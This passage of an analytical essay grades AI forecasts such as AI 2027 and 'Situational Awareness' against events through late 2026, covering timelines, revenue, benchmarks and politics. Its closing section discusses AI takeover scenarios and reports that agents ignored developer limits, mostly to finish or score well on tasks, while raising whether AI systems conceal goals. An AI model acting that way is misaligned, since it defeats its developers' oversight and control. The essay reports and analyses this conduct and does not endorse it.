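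Lifland and his co-authors published quickly, warned of possible errors, and used the forecast to argue for a pause. They already wanted stronger limits, so the new dates suited their policy. But the forecast will be easy to check, and they would be embarrassed if the events it predicts for 2027 didn't happen.

### Forecasts that moved in both directions

Kokotajlo's median forecast for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 before AI 2027 came out. *Introducing AI 2027* explains that the team kept the earlier year partly because changing it would have been annoying. The same post suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one faster than about four-fifths of the possibilities.

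| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | Not given |
| January 2026 | Fully automated coding | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Fully automated coding | Mid-2028 | About mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Fully automated coding | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

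The milestones differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The last milestone is harder to reach than automated coding, so Lifland's move in November is even larger than it appears. From August, the forecasts also assumed that progress would be as fast as technically possible.

The later dates came partly from a new model, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Published that December, it predicted fully automated coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. The November report suggested that this correction had gone too far. In the spring, the forecasts had begun to shift toward earlier dates. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that, by Kokotajlo's estimate, the length of coding task AI could complete was doubling about every four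 months instead of every five and a half.

Such dates are very sensitive to small changes in assumptions, as a simple model from the August update shows. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up coding, and suppose that u − 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a u of 2 in August, a doubling time of 5 months, and a u of 20 at full automation. On these estimates, u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so full automation arrives in May 2028. Two other sets of numbers were also defensible that summer. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, full automation arrives in November 2027. If the doubling time is still 5 months but AI was speeding up coding by only 20 per cent in August, the top of the range in one study, it arrives in May 2029.

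### "Situational Awareness" after two years

In mid-2026 a website that tracks Aschenbrenner's predictions published a scorecard of the eight main ones. It rated three as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too far in the future to grade. The site's maker disclosed an interest in attracting visitors and considerable help from Claude in writing the grades, but also listed in advance the evidence that would change each grade.

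The predictions on track were that models would outperform college graduates at much knowledge work, that effective compute would keep growing at roughly the same rate as before, and that investment would rise sharply. Investment had exceeded Aschenbrenner's forecasts.

Aschenbrenner wrongly predicted that open models would fade as American companies kept their best methods secret. Chinese open models were only three to six months behind the best closed ones, and far cheaper. The very best models were still closed, as one reader pointed out, but Aschenbrenner wanted to lock down the laboratories to deny China the technology, and a lead of a few months only delays China's access to it. That delay would matter more during the intelligence explosion he imagined, when each year would bring ten years of progress and a six-month lead would be worth five years. His security argument therefore depends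 on the explosion happening, and the evidence so far comes from a period without one.

Two parts of the scorecard are already out of date. It put AI revenue well behind Aschenbrenner's sketch of about $100 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that figure by July, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), although no single AI company had. The scorecard also left open whether AI would do an AI researcher's work by 2027, because nobody had shown AI doing research on its own from start to finish. AI has since solved major open problems in mathematics, and the November study found it speeding up research inside Anthropic. The prediction still has a year left, but it looks considerably more likely to come true than it did in June.

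The government project also remains open, since its date has not arrived.

### Most forecasters expected too little

Todd, who writes about AGI, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The public and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

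| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, score on the FrontierMath test | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Superforecasters, combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers' median, AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| AI 2027, revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion a year | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |

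Todd concluded that AI 2027, which many people had considered extreme, was among the most accurate forecasts. This conclusion supports his own position, since he had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. But he also reported that he had given AI only a 7 per cent chance of solving such a mathematical problem by the end of 2027.

The pattern has exceptions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts in a survey about that year were mostly close. The median for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, against an actual 40.7, though the median for a hacking test was 20 points too low. Forecasters seem to have gone wrong mainly about 2026, when progress sped up. Todd also notes that most of them correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth so far, which a list of only test scores and revenue would not show.

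### The political and strategic predictions

The scenarios do much worse when their predictions about companies' security, rivalry and governments are graded separately. The table covers the main predictions of this kind, most of them from AI 2027.

| Prediction | Due | Position in early December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading American company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | Late 2025 | The writers put the lead at 0 to 2 months | Wrong |
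| The Pentagon contracts directly with the leading company | Early 2026 | It signed a contract with Anthropic in 2025, then blacklisted the company | Half right |
| China merges its AI projects and concentrates its computing power | Mid-2026 | No public sign of it | Wrong so far |
| The leading company can resist criminal hackers and disloyal staff | Mid-2026 | The writers doubt that OpenAI or Anthropic can | Probably wrong |
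| Chinese spies steal the leading American model | February 2027 | Not due | Open |
| The US government brings the leading companies into one project ("Situational Awareness") | 2027 to 2028 | Not due, and the companies remain separate | Open |

The AI Futures Project itself marked its passage "China Wakes Up" as a miss. The project had correctly predicted that Chinese models would be about six months behind; one analysis put the gap at seven months. But it had also expected the gap to push Beijing into a national programme, and a government's reaction is much harder to extrapolate from trends.

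The forecasting group FutureSearch, which contributed to AI 2027's original timelines but was more sceptical than its writers, has judged the scenario more generously. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) found an "unnerving number of parallels" with events, especially in dealings between Washington and the AI companies. In the story, officials sideline people at the leading company who sympathise with AI safety. In February 2026 the defence secretary declared all of Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because it refused to drop some limits on how the military could use its models. A federal judge later blocked the designation. The Pentagon also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which the president uses in one of the story's endings.

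These parallels are looser than they sound. In AI 2027 the government and the leading company grow steadily closer, whereas the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out. The president in the story uses the act to gather computing power for a safer project, but the real threat to use it was meant to make a company remove safeguards. FutureSearch acknowledged that it could not measure how many details were right, and noted that China, a major part of the story, was largely absent from events.

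Loose matching can affect whether an event seems early or late, as well as the grade a prediction gets. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. FutureSearch compared this with a passage about a model with strong hacking skills in late 2025, which would mean it happened a few months later than predicted. The tracker in Hamburg compared it with a more capable model predicted for early 2027, which meant it happened nearly a year earlier than predicted.

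### Why the endings remain untested

AI 2027's two endings, one in extinction and the other in survival, share almost all of their history up to the committee's decision about Agent-4 in the autumn of 2027. A good record up to 2026 is therefore not evidence for one ending over the other.

The record can still change a reader's estimate of the danger. Suppose someone in 2025 thought that very fast progress had a 30 per cent chance, and that it would lead to an AI takeover one time in five. The chance of a takeover by that route was then 6 per cent. If the events of 2026 raise the chance of very fast progress to 70 per cent, the chance of a takeover rises to 14 per cent. The one-in-five estimate stays the same, because test scores and revenue provide almost no evidence about whether such progress would lead to a takeover. Similarly, the physicists of 1940 were right that a uranium bomb was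 possible, but this did not show that their fears about Germany were correct.

Judging the endings would take better evidence on whether AI systems pursue and conceal goals of their own, whether companies notice, and whether anyone stops in time. The break-ins of 2026 bear on the first question because agents ignored limits their developers had set, though mostly to complete or score well on their assigned tasks. The decision to slow down may also differ from the one in AI 2027, where a single committee can make it because OpenBrain is months ahead of its American rivals. With several companies within two months of each other, another would soon carry on the work if one committee stopped.
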